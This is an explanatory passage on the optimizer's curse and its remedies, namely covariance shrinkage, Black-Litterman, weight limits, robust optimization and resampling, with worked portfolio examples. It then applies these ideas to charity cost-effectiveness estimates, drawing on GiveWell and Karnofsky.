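The optimizer's curse also applies to estimated risks. Suppose 100 assets are uncorrelated and equally volatile, and an investor estimates their covariance matrix from 400 periods of returns. The true eigenvalues are all equal, but the estimated ones range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value. An optimizer that minimizes risk puts the most weight on the combinations of assets with the lowest estimated variance, where the true variance is up to about four times the estimate.

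In 2003, Ledoit and Wolf, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, argued that nobody should use the plain historical estimate for portfolio optimization, because its errors are of the kind most likely to upset an optimizer. They replace it with a weighted average,

(1 − a) × historical estimate + a × target,

where the target is a simpler matrix with much less noise. In *Improved estimation of the covariance matrix of stock returns* (2003), they use a target in which stocks move together only through a single market index. Another common target has equal variances and no correlations.

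The best weight a is the expected squared error of the historical estimate, divided by that error plus the squared distance between the target and the true matrix. This is the share 1 − k from the earlier formula, with the target as the prior mean. Ledoit and Wolf estimate both quantities from the data, so the investor only has to choose the target. If there are many more observations than assets, a is close to zero. In their 2004 paper, they point out that the historical estimate is poor when there are about as many variables as observations, which is often the case in real problems. Their later method, nonlinear shrinkage, adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

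In the two-asset example, shrinking halfway to the uncorrelated target halves the correlation from 0.95 to 0.475. The eigenvalues change from 0.078 and 0.002 to 0.059 and 0.021, so the condition number falls from 39 to less than 3. With the same mistaken return estimates of 5.5% and 5%, the portfolio weights are about 57% and 43% instead of 143% and −43%.

But Ledoit and Wolf's method would shrink much less here. With 25 years of monthly data on two assets, the covariance matrix is already accurate, and the best a is about 1.4%, which gives weights of 123% and −23%. Halving the correlation works in this example, even though the correlation was right, because it limits a bet on a false difference in returns. So finding the most accurate covariance matrix won't necessarily protect an investor from errors in the estimated returns.

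### Starting from the market portfolio

In 1990, at Goldman Sachs, Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed a method that deals with the returns directly. The investor supplies the covariance matrix Σ, the weights w of the market portfolio, and opinions about returns, called views, each with a standard deviation.

1. Calculate the expected returns that would make the market portfolio optimal, γΣw. These implied returns serve as the prior mean.
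2. Combine them with the views using the multi-asset version of the shrinkage formula.
3. Optimize the portfolio with the combined returns.

An investor without any views simply holds the market portfolio, so historical average returns can't cause extreme positions.

Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2012), in *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, work through an example with eight stock and bond indices. Their investor expects American stocks to beat a mix of French, German and British stocks by 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 5%. The implied returns give a difference of −1.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.7%. The investor therefore moves k = 16.7²/(16.7² + 5²) = 92% of the way from the implied figure to the view, which gives −1.5 + 0.92 × 6.5 = 4.5%.

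This one view moves French stocks from 6% of the portfolio to −6.5%, German stocks from 6% to −3.4%, and American stocks from 30% to about 61%. Canadian stocks and the bonds keep their market weights, because the method changes the weights only of assets that appear in a view.

The size of the change depends heavily on a setting called τ, which multiplies the variance of the implied returns. The 16.7% measures how much the difference varies from year to year, and its long-run average is much less uncertain. Under one interpretation, τ is 1 divided by the number of periods of data. With the 18 years in this example, k would be 38% and the combined estimate would be 1.0% instead of 4.5%.

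Michaud and colleagues object that investors often lower τ until the short positions disappear. In the example, this leaves French stocks at exactly 0%. They argue that disliking a portfolio is not a good reason to revise the beliefs that produced it. They are right about how people use τ, but they go too far in saying that Black–Litterman does nothing explicit about estimation error. Both τ and the standard deviations of the views describe how uncertain the returns are. Still, the method treats the covariance matrix as exact, and its forecasts are only as good as the assumption that the market portfolio is close to optimal.

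### Limits and penalties

Many investors forbid short positions, even though the truly best portfolio may well contain some. In 2003, Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma showed that for an investor who minimizes variance, the ban has the same effect as shrinking the covariance matrix.

Let S be the estimated covariance matrix. For each asset i, let λᵢ measure how quickly risk would fall if the investor could short a little of it. For assets in the portfolio, λᵢ is zero. The best portfolio without short positions is then also the best unrestricted portfolio for a different matrix, in which the entry for assets i and j is

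Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ.

Suppose two assets have estimated volatilities of 20% and 24% and a correlation of 0.95. Without limits on the weights, the minimum-variance portfolio holds 187.5% in the first asset and −87.5% in the second. With a ban on short positions, it holds only the first asset, and λ₂ is 0.0456 − 0.04 = 0.0056. Subtracting λ₂ from the covariance and 2λ₂ from the second asset's variance lowers the correlation to 0.93 and the second asset's volatility to 21.5%. With these adjusted inputs, an unrestricted optimizer would also hold only the first asset.

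Banning short sales helps because an optimizer tends to short assets with high estimated covariances, and the highest estimates are more likely to be too high. But when the estimates are right, the ban prevents a useful hedge. In the example, it would raise volatility from 18.7% to 20%.

A cap on individual weights does the opposite, raising the covariances of assets that reach it. In *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang add a term that the original proof left out for this case. They find that the results still hold, because the term lowers every entry of the covariance matrix by the same amount and so doesn't change the minimum-variance portfolio. They also show that, with normally distributed returns, the adjusted matrix fits the data best among those whose minimum-variance portfolio respects the limits. An investor who imposes limits is therefore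 acting on a belief about the covariance matrix, perhaps without realizing it.

A penalty on large positions has a similar effect without a sharp cutoff. Subtracting (γc/2) times the sum of the squared weights from utility gives the same solution as raising every asset's variance by c. With c = 0.04 in the two-asset example, the mix is 57% and 43%, the same as with the halved correlation, but the overall position is half as large.

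Limits and penalties mainly make the solution less sensitive to changes in the estimates. They don't make the estimated returns more accurate, so a forecast based on those returns still tends to be too high.

### Planning for the worst case

In robust optimization, the decision-maker specifies a set U of all the inputs the plan should withstand, without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value over U. The plan must satisfy every constraint for every input in U. According to Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, this approach assumes that the decision-maker must fix the whole plan before learning the true inputs, can't tolerate any constraint violation while the inputs are in U, and takes no responsibility for what happens outside it.

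Suppose the farmer from the earlier example thinks a hectare of maize might need up to 4.1 units of water instead of 4. The robust plan is to plant 52.4 hectares of wheat and 47.6 of maize, which stays within the 300 units even in the worst case. With maize at €600 a hectare, this plan earns €49,524 instead of €50,000, so the protection costs about 1% of the profit.

Protection also worsened the objective by less than 1% in the NETLIB problems described earlier, including PILOT4. This makes sense if those problems have many nearly optimal plans, because some of these will rely less on large quantities that almost cancel. The loss may not always be this small, because the NETLIB figure is for errors of only 0.1% and the loss grows with the size of the uncertainty set.

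Robust optimization also prevents disappointment, but very cautiously. The promised value is the worst the decision could deliver for any inputs in the uncertainty set, so the delivered value can't be lower if the true inputs are in the set. It will usually be higher, so the promised value should be read as a guaranteed minimum rather than a forecast.

Protecting against every error at once can be wasteful. Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients, and an error in each could raise resource use by up to one unit. Full protection requires a reserve of 100 units, although all 100 errors are very unlikely to raise resource use together. In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed protecting only against the worst case in which at most Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of violating a constraint with n uncertain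 coefficients is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)). With Γ = 31, the reserve in this example falls to 31 units, and the chance of a violation is still below 1%. Adding this protection to a linear program produces another linear program, so the problem stays easy to solve.

The independence assumption matters a lot because a drought may make every crop need more water at the same time. A reserve of 31 units could then cover less than a third of the shortfall.

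### Why the shape of the set matters

For a portfolio, giving the uncertainty set the same shape as the noise leaves the mix of risky assets unchanged. Errors in average returns have a covariance matrix proportional to Σ, so this set contains all returns μ for which (μ − μ̂)′Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂) is at most κ².

1. A portfolio with weights w and volatility σ = √(w′Σw) has a worst-case expected return of w′μ̂ − κσ. The deduction depends only on the portfolio's volatility.
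2. Among portfolios with the same volatility, the best is therefore the one with the highest estimated return. This is the plug-in mix, with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ̂.
3. If R is the promised Sharpe ratio of that mix, its worst-case utility is (R − κ)σ − γσ²/2. This is highest at σ = (R − κ)/γ, compared with R/γ for plug-in optimization.

The robust investor multiplies every position by 1 − κ/R, or holds only cash if κ is larger than R. In the two-asset example, R is 0.277. With κ = 0.1, the investor puts 36% less into the risky assets but still splits that smaller amount 143% to −43% between them. If the set is large enough to contain the true returns with 95% confidence after 25 years of data, κ is 0.49 and the investor holds only cash. The same happens at any confidence level above about 62%.

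This addresses plug-in investors' tendency to take positions that are too large, but not the unstable mix. If the set instead lets each return vary separately by up to e, the short position disappears once e exceeds about 0.12 percentage points, and the whole risky part goes into the first asset. It stays there as e grows, until the investor holds only cash, because the worst case lowers both returns equally and the first still looks better. A set that limits the sum of the squared errors moves the mix toward equal weights. So three reasonable ways of describing the same uncertainty lead to quite different portfolios.

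Ovalle and colleagues object that the shape and size of an uncertainty set are often subjective and hard to infer from limited data, and that choosing them can be as difficult as estimating the covariance matrix. Stochastic optimization, the main alternative to using uncertainty sets, requires a probability distribution for the inputs. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski argue that this distribution is often an oversimplified guess, which adds new uncertainty. Both objections are fair, because choosing a set or a distribution requires knowledge that the data may not contain.

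Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise between the two. It guards against every probability distribution within a certain distance of the one estimated from the data, though the decision-maker still has to choose that distance. Hu shows how to turn such worst-case problems into ordinary single-stage ones for mean-variance portfolios, using two common measures of distance.

Worst-case plans can also be too cautious because the uncertainty set includes implausibly good opportunities. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) considers a company that wants to improve one store's product range. The store's best past range earned $21 per customer, and the local manager knows the customers, so the company doubts that any range could earn much more. Sturt removes from the uncertainty set all inputs under which some plan would earn more than a given ceiling, and shows how each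 plan's guarantee improves as the ceiling falls. The company can then compare plans without committing to an exact ceiling.

Sturt proves that the largest possible improvement is the difference between the value the decision-maker can guarantee by choosing before learning the inputs and the best value they could achieve by choosing afterward, if the inputs were the least favorable in the set. This difference can be large when the options are separate alternatives, such as product ranges or routes. It is zero for the portfolio problems above, so a ceiling wouldn't help there.

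### Averaging over resampled inputs

Richard and Robert Michaud's patented method adjusts the optimized portfolio rather than the estimates used to produce it. It simulates many alternative histories from the estimates, optimizes a portfolio for each one, and averages the portfolios. This is similar to bagging in machine learning.

Without limits on the weights, resampling the returns and averaging the resulting portfolios gives back the original portfolio. The weights Σ⁻¹μ̂/γ are proportional to the estimated returns, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Resampling has an effect only when the weights respond nonlinearly to the inputs, for example because of a ban on short positions.

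With such a ban, the optimizer in the two-asset example puts everything into the first asset. Suppose the investor repeatedly resamples the half-point difference between the returns, using its standard error of 1.3 points. The first asset gets 100% in about 57% of the samples and nothing in about 27%, and the rest give a mix of the two assets. The average allocation is 65% to the first asset and 35% to the second.

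Averaging also smooths out the jumps in linear programs. If the farmer's estimate of the profit on maize has a standard error of €50, the averaged plan goes from 21 hectares of maize at an estimate of €390 to 29 hectares at €410, while plug-in optimization would go from none to 50. The averaged plan always satisfies the land and water limits, because every plan in the average does. But averaging works only when the options can be mixed, so it can't help a city choose between two bridges.

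A more stable plan doesn't necessarily have a higher expected profit. The farmer's profit is linear in the uncertain profit on maize, so the plan that is best for the expected inputs also has the highest expected profit. If €410 is a proper posterior mean, that plan is 50 hectares of each crop, and the averaged plan earns about €210 less on average. Resampling may still do better than plug-in optimization when €410 is only a raw estimate. Michaud and colleagues show that their portfolios are better diversified than Black–Litterman ones with the same inputs, but we can't conclude from diversification alone that they earn more or carry less risk in later years.

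### The same two assets under each remedy

One can also shrink the two return estimates directly. Halving the gap between them gives 5.375% and 5.125%. The weights are then proportional to 5.375 − 0.95 × 5.125 = 0.506 and 5.125 − 0.95 × 5.375 = 0.019, or about 96% and 4%. The table compares this with the other remedies, and its last column shows each portfolio's return if the first asset actually returned 5.5%.

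| Method | Weights | Promised Sharpe ratio | Delivered, if both assets return 5% | Delivered, if the first returns 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in optimization | 143% / −43% | 0.277 | 0.243 | 0.277 |
| Worst case, covariance-shaped set (κ = 0.1) | 143% / −43% | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.277 |
| Ban on short positions | 100% / 0% | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| Half the gap between returns | 96% / 4% | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
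| Ban on short positions, with resampling | 65% / 35% | 0.269 | 0.253 | 0.269 |
| Half the correlation | 57% / 43% | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.267 |

Halving the correlation gives one of the best portfolios but by far the worst forecast, because the halved correlation makes the portfolio look much less risky than it is. The predicted ratio is therefore even higher than with plug-in optimization. An investor who uses an altered covariance matrix to choose a portfolio should use the original matrix to predict that portfolio's risk.

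The remedies that change the mix gain up to 0.010 if the difference in returns is not real and lose up to 0.010 if it is. A half-point difference with a standard error of 1.3 points is weak evidence of a real difference, which favors these remedies.

### One correction, many settings

Several of these methods are the same correction in different forms. For example, the penalty on squared weights replaces each eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix with λ + c. With T years of data, the noise in the estimated return along the corresponding eigenvector has variance λ/T. If a Bayesian investor's prior for the true return along that eigenvector has mean zero and variance λ²/(cT), the shrinkage formula gives k = λ/(λ + c). The investor divides the shrunk estimate by λ to get the position, so the original estimate is multiplied by 1/(λ + c), as it is with the penalty.

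For the two assets, with c = 0.04 and 25 years of data, this prior has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for the average of the two expected returns but only 0.28 points for the difference between them, which is sensible for two funds that own mostly the same shares. The investor keeps 66% of the estimated average return but less than 5% of the estimated difference. The penalty, the halved correlation and this prior all give the same 57/43 mix, but only the prior provides corrected returns for the forecast.

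Each method gives the decision-maker a new setting to choose, such as the spread of the prior, the target matrix, τ, the cap on each weight or the size of the uncertainty set. The best choice can depend on facts that are themselves uncertain. In simulations by Ovalle and colleagues, shrinkage that ignored correlations gave the best balance of risk and stability when the assets had similar volatilities, while shrinkage that used the correlations did better when the volatilities differed. Testing many settings on past data and keeping the best one is also an optimization over noisy scores, so the chosen setting will tend to look better than it is.

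Choosing one setting is still easier than estimating hundreds of inputs precisely, and a rough choice can be good enough. Suppose the true difference between two similar assets' expected returns typically has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and its estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points. The best k is then 14%. On a scale where using the raw estimate gives an average regret of 100 from errors in this difference, keeping half the estimated difference gives 29, using the best k gives 14, and ignoring the estimate gives 16.

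But these figures depend on the assumption that true differences have a standard deviation of half a point. If it were 2 points, ignoring the estimate would cause two and a half times as much regret as using it unchanged.

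## What follows for people who act on rough estimates

A donor who estimates how much good each of several charities does per dollar and gives to the one with the highest estimate is doing plug-in optimization. So is a manager who ranks projects by expected profit. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that the optimizer's curse can also affect informal judgments, such as a feeling that one cause is more worthwhile than another. Those judgments are uncertain too, and people still pick the option that looks best.

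Charity is an especially hard case because donors rarely learn how much good their donations did. A company finds out whether a product made money, but nobody can count the children who would have died without mosquito nets.

### The case against taking estimates literally

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued against donors who calculate each option's value from a formula, often by multiplying several guesses, and then choose the highest result however uncertain it is. These donors often say their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and that the charity would still be excellent if it wasted 75% of its money.

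Karnofsky thought that acting on rough estimates led to absurd choices. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same $1,000 would save two lives if given to medical research. That person should let the child drown, according to these figures. The approach also creates bad incentives. If all donors chose this way, a charity would do best to announce that it ran a high-value program and then publish nothing about its results.

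His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate handled this kind of problem with a formula that gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

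Karnofsky concluded that donors should combine every estimate with a prior but could rarely do this sensibly with an explicit formula. Luke Muehlhauser was more optimistic. His 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction to a general audience and called the solution "rather straightforward". One of his examples was Karnofsky facing an analysis that gave an astronomical expected value to reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Muehlhauser thought some skepticism was justified.

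### When the adjustment changes the choice

Suppose charities of a certain kind provide 10 years of healthy life per $1,000 on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10. A donor has estimates for two of them. The shrinkage formula from the previous section gives:

| | Estimate | Standard error | Share of the distance from 10 kept | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First charity | 100 | 50 | 4% | 13.5 |
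| Second charity | 20 | 5 | 80% | 18.0 |

The second charity is the better choice, even though the first looks five times as good. The first would need an estimate of 218 to be an equally good choice.

A flat discount wouldn't have shown this, because cutting both estimates by 90% still leaves the first charity five times as good. The right discounts are 87% for the first and 10% for the second. Karnofsky criticized flat discounts because their size has no clear connection to how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior.

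The order changes only because the errors differ. If both estimates had a standard error of 50, the adjusted values would be 13.5 and 10.4. With a standard error of 5, they would be 82 and 18. When the prior and the errors are the same for both options, the adjustment changes the forecast but not the choice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought this was usually the case, and that the main lesson was to plan for a worse result than the estimate.

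A donor comparing ten vaccination programs with equally good evidence can therefore use the raw ranking. The adjustment matters much more when the donor compares vaccinations with, say, a campaign to change a government's aid policy.

Even then, the less certain option isn't always the worse choice, because the adjustment depends on how large the error is compared with the real differences among similar charities. Political campaigns may differ from one another far more than vaccination programs do. If the first charity belonged to a group whose true values had a standard deviation of 50, the donor should keep half of the estimate's distance from the average, which would give an adjusted value of 55.

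### Where would the prior come from?

Christian Smith, who wrote the Coverage Critic essay, worked as a research analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with plenty of past estimates and accurate measurements of their outcomes. But nobody has rigorously measured the results of most philanthropic programs, and some causes are too new for anyone to have done so.

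He also doubts that people can fill the gap with numbers that express their beliefs. He imagines asking several atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists. One might answer 10%, another 1% and another 0.001%. All are low, but they differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so a calculation could lead to completely different advice depending on which answer it used. When he tries to estimate the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

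Smith calls the Bayesian solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have. He also criticizes Karnofsky, arguing that anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula. So if Karnofsky thinks an explicit calculation would usually be unreasonable, perhaps his intuitions aren't priors. Smith would call what Karnofsky does ordinary critical thinking.

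Some of Karnofsky's readers thought his argument was about miscalculating expected value. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, replied that choosing the option with the highest expected value is not very controversial if one calculates it correctly. A correct expected value already accounts for the prior and the quality of the evidence, so the mistake is to treat raw data as expected values. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, answered that maximizing expected value can be the right goal but a bad working method, because explicit calculations are so hard to get right.

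Ord is right about the logic, but his reply doesn't give anyone a prior. In the two-charity example, moderate changes in the assumptions are enough to reverse the choice:

| Change to the example | First charity | Second charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| True values have a standard deviation of 5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| True values have a standard deviation of 20 | 22.4 | 19.4 |
| True values average 20 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
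| First estimate has a standard error of 30 | 19.0 | 18.0 |

A donor can't use the formula to find out whether the true values have a standard deviation of 10 or 20. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, used real figures to show how much the assumed spread can matter. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that only about 5% of charities do as well. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

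The shape of the prior matters too, especially for extreme claims. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if refused. If the number is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify paying. Karnofsky responds by assuming a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate X with an error as large as X itself. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which falls as claims grow beyond 1. It is 0.5 for a claim of 1, 0.10 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100.

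Ord objected that a normal or log-normal distribution is wrong for this case. The result does seem to depend mostly on the normal prior, because it makes a true value of 100 almost impossible from the start. Suppose instead that true values typically vary by a factor of ten around 1, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. Applied to the logarithms, the same formula gives a best guess of 10 for a claim of 100, and a best guess of 100 for a claim of 10,000. The donor still discounts large claims heavily, but larger claims lead to higher best guesses.

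Smith's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact adjusted values, but not to go back to the raw ones. A donor who ranks charities by their raw estimates acts as if all true values were equally likely, and hardly anyone believes that. A vague prior can be good enough. In the restaurant example, Karnofsky noted that BeerAdvocate gave no formal justification for adding ten reviews rather than one or 100. But adding even one is enough to make the older restaurant rank higher, so nobody has to choose the number carefully.

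### Adjusting the inputs or the result

GiveWell applies these arguments routinely, mostly by adjusting the individual inputs to a calculation instead of the final figure, as its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explained in 2023. For example, a long-running study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. No other study had replicated this, and the treatment had much smaller effects on things that might explain the higher income, such as years of schooling. GiveWell therefore cut the effect in its calculation by 87%, to 1.3%.

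Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, had proposed that GiveWell instead calculate a range of possible values for each program and rank the programs by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell rejected this because its inputs already reflected its skepticism, so the rule would penalize uncertain programs twice.

The two-charity example supports GiveWell. If the donor ranks the charities by 20th percentile using the raw estimates and their errors, the first scores 58 and the second 16, so the donor still picks the wrong charity by a wide margin. If the donor uses the adjusted values, the ranking can penalize uncertainty too much. A third charity with an adjusted value of 20 and a standard deviation of 9 would have a 20th percentile of 12.4, compared with 14.2 for the second charity, so the donor would reject it even though it does more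 good on average. Ranking by a low percentile makes sense for someone who especially wants to avoid a bad outcome, but it isn't a substitute for a prior.

Adjusting inputs works only if someone remembers to do it. GiveWell found that it had been reducing the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. The tests behind those figures were so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. In another calculation, rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhea in Bihar, India, but 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. GiveWell considered this implausible, partly because a trial in India had shown that the rotavirus vaccine cut severe cases of gastroenteritis by 54%.

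In both cases, GiveWell noticed an odd output and traced it to a doubtful input. GiveWell also admits it can't tell whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it almost never observes the true values.

### Weighing several arguments

Karnofsky proposed a less formal approach, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A person using it considers a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. Karnofsky contrasted this with sequence thinking, in which a person makes a best guess at each step of a single chain of reasoning and accepts whatever follows.

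He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the chances of space colonization. In the sequence version, the donor calculates the value of the space charity and then cuts it by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95% for various doubts. Together these divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still wins because the original number was so large. In the cluster version, the calculation is one uncertain point in favor of the space charity. The vaccination charity wins because it seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities like it have done well before.

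A single bad step can make the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning wrong. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). The argument depends on ten conditions, each with an estimated probability of 50% to 80%, so the chance that all hold is between 0.1% and 11%. If one condition really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the result is wrong by a factor of thousands.

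The shrinkage formula also gives more weight to an estimate backed by several arguments, as long as their errors are independent. If four independent analyses of the first charity each have a standard error of 50 and average 100, their average has a standard error of 25. The adjusted value rises from 13.5 to 22.4, so the first charity now beats the second. Analyses that rely on the same study shouldn't count as separate arguments, because their errors are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, four analyses raise the adjusted value only to 15.4, and even an unlimited number would raise it no higher than 16.7.

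Limiting how much a very large number can count is harder to justify. Under Karnofsky's approach, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting global poverty gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. This protects against wild errors, but donors will also miss some opportunities that really are far better than the rest. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends the general idea that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Hesitating makes most sense when they can use the delay to learn something. If they must choose today and have already allowed for their doubts in the probability, it's less clear why they should allow for them again.

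Karnofsky acknowledges the danger, saying he was at first too resistant to several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries. He had taken them for naive chains of logic and hadn't realized how much research supported them. He recommends sequence thinking for finding and discussing new ideas, and cluster thinking for the final decision.

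### Dividing the money equally

A donor could also ignore the estimates and give the same amount to every charity on a list. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended simple rules of this kind, partly by citing the finding that equal weights are hard to beat in portfolio choice. He argues that people who ignore most of the data can't mistake its noise for a pattern. The rule may be wrong in a consistent way, but when there are many options and little data, that error can do less harm than the noise would.

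The evidence from portfolios doesn't carry over easily to charity. Much of what investors lose by trusting noisy estimates comes from extra risk, which doesn't matter to donors who only want to do as much good as possible on average. Suppose ten charities have true values with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, as before, and every estimate has a standard error of 50. The highest estimate will be about 88 on average, while the true value of that charity will be about 13. The estimate is far too high, but giving everything to that charity still does more good than dividing the money equally, which achieves only 10. If the standard error were 10, the charity with the highest estimate would be worth about 21.

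Equal division also depends heavily on which charities are on the list. If somebody adds ten charities that achieve nothing, the average falls from 10 to 5.

Still, there are good reasons to divide money among several charities. A small charity may run out of useful ways to spend it, and errors in the estimates may not be random. If charities supply their own figures, a donor who always picks the highest may be picking the charity that exaggerates most. Equal division then protects against manipulation. It is most sensible when the donor has already removed the weak options and can't tell the remaining ones apart.

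### Checking whether the choice survives

Whatever method people use, they can vary the inputs within a plausible range and see whether they would still make the same choice. GiveWell decided to do this more routinely, and planned to give a 25th and a 75th percentile alongside its best guess for each important input. It chooses these percentiles by judgment, because a study's confidence interval doesn't cover doubts about the study's design. In an example for mosquito nets in Uganda, its best guess was that the nets did 18 times as much good as giving people cash, with a range from 7 to 27.

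How much such a range matters depends on the decision. Nets still look much better than cash at the low end, so choosing nets over cash is fairly safe, but the choice between nets and a program estimated at 15 times the value of cash is less so. Even there, the ranking can be reliable when the two ranges overlap a lot. If both programs prevent malaria in Uganda, an error in the local death rate affects both estimates in the same way. It's therefore better to change a shared input for all the options at once and see whether the ranking changes than to compare separate ranges.

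If the choice does change easily, there are two possible reasons. The options may be nearly equal, in which case it hardly matters which one the donor picks, as with the flat objectives discussed earlier. Or the donor may know so little that one option could be far better than the other. The following table compares a near-tie with the original two-charity example, assuming independent errors:

| | Adjusted values (standard deviations) | Chance that the lower-ranked charity is really better | Average gain from finding out for certain |
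|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 18 (1) and 17.5 (1) | 36% | 0.35 |
| Original example | 18 (4.5) and 13.5 (9.8) | 34% | 2.4 |

The donor is about equally likely to choose wrongly in both cases, but knowing the answer is worth seven times as much in the second. Research that settled the question would be worth about 12% of the budget there, compared with 2% for the near-tie. These are upper limits, because real research rarely settles a question completely. Estimating is still useful when the choice is unstable, because it helps the donor judge how much the options could differ, and so whether to investigate further or just pick one.

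A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests putting the most effort into trying to disprove the options that look best. This makes sense because those options are the most likely to have inflated estimates and are the ones a donor might actually choose. Christian Smith recommends funding projects whose results people can measure soon, so that they learn how far to trust their models.

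These checks can miss problems. As the farm example showed, testing too narrow a range can miss the point where the best choice changes. And if a calculation leaves out an important benefit or harm, changing the other inputs won't reveal it. GiveWell acknowledges this, and it also asks whether experts are enthusiastic about a program and whether the people running it have a good record.

### When skepticism becomes an excuse

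People can use all of this to dismiss any estimate they don't like. Karnofsky saw this risk in his own approach and warned in the 2011 post that relying on one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, and that too strong a prior makes people ignore new evidence.

Suppose a donor is convinced that all charities are about equally good, with true values between roughly 8 and 12 (a standard deviation of 1). The second charity's estimate of 20, with a standard error of 5, would raise the donor's estimate of its value only from 10 to 10.4. If ten independent studies of the same quality averaged 20, the donor's estimate would rise only to 12.9, compared with 19.8 under the original prior. But an average that far outside the range the donor expected should make the donor wonder whether the prior was wrong.

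How people treat low estimates can show whether their caution is real or an excuse. Shrinkage works in both directions, as Ord pointed out, so an uncertain estimate that is below average should go up. In the example, a charity with an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 50 has an adjusted value of 9.6, nearly as good as average. Someone who discounts impressive but uncertain results and accepts disappointing ones at face value isn't making a Bayesian adjustment.

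Skepticism can also turn into a preference for whatever is normal. Karnofsky suggests that the stranger a conclusion is, the more evidence people should demand. He thinks many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, demand too little. But he believes that most people stick to conventional views far too much.

Good evidence should be able to overcome the doubt. GiveWell barely reduced the estimated effect of giving children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season, because the randomized trials seemed well run and their results were reasonably consistent.
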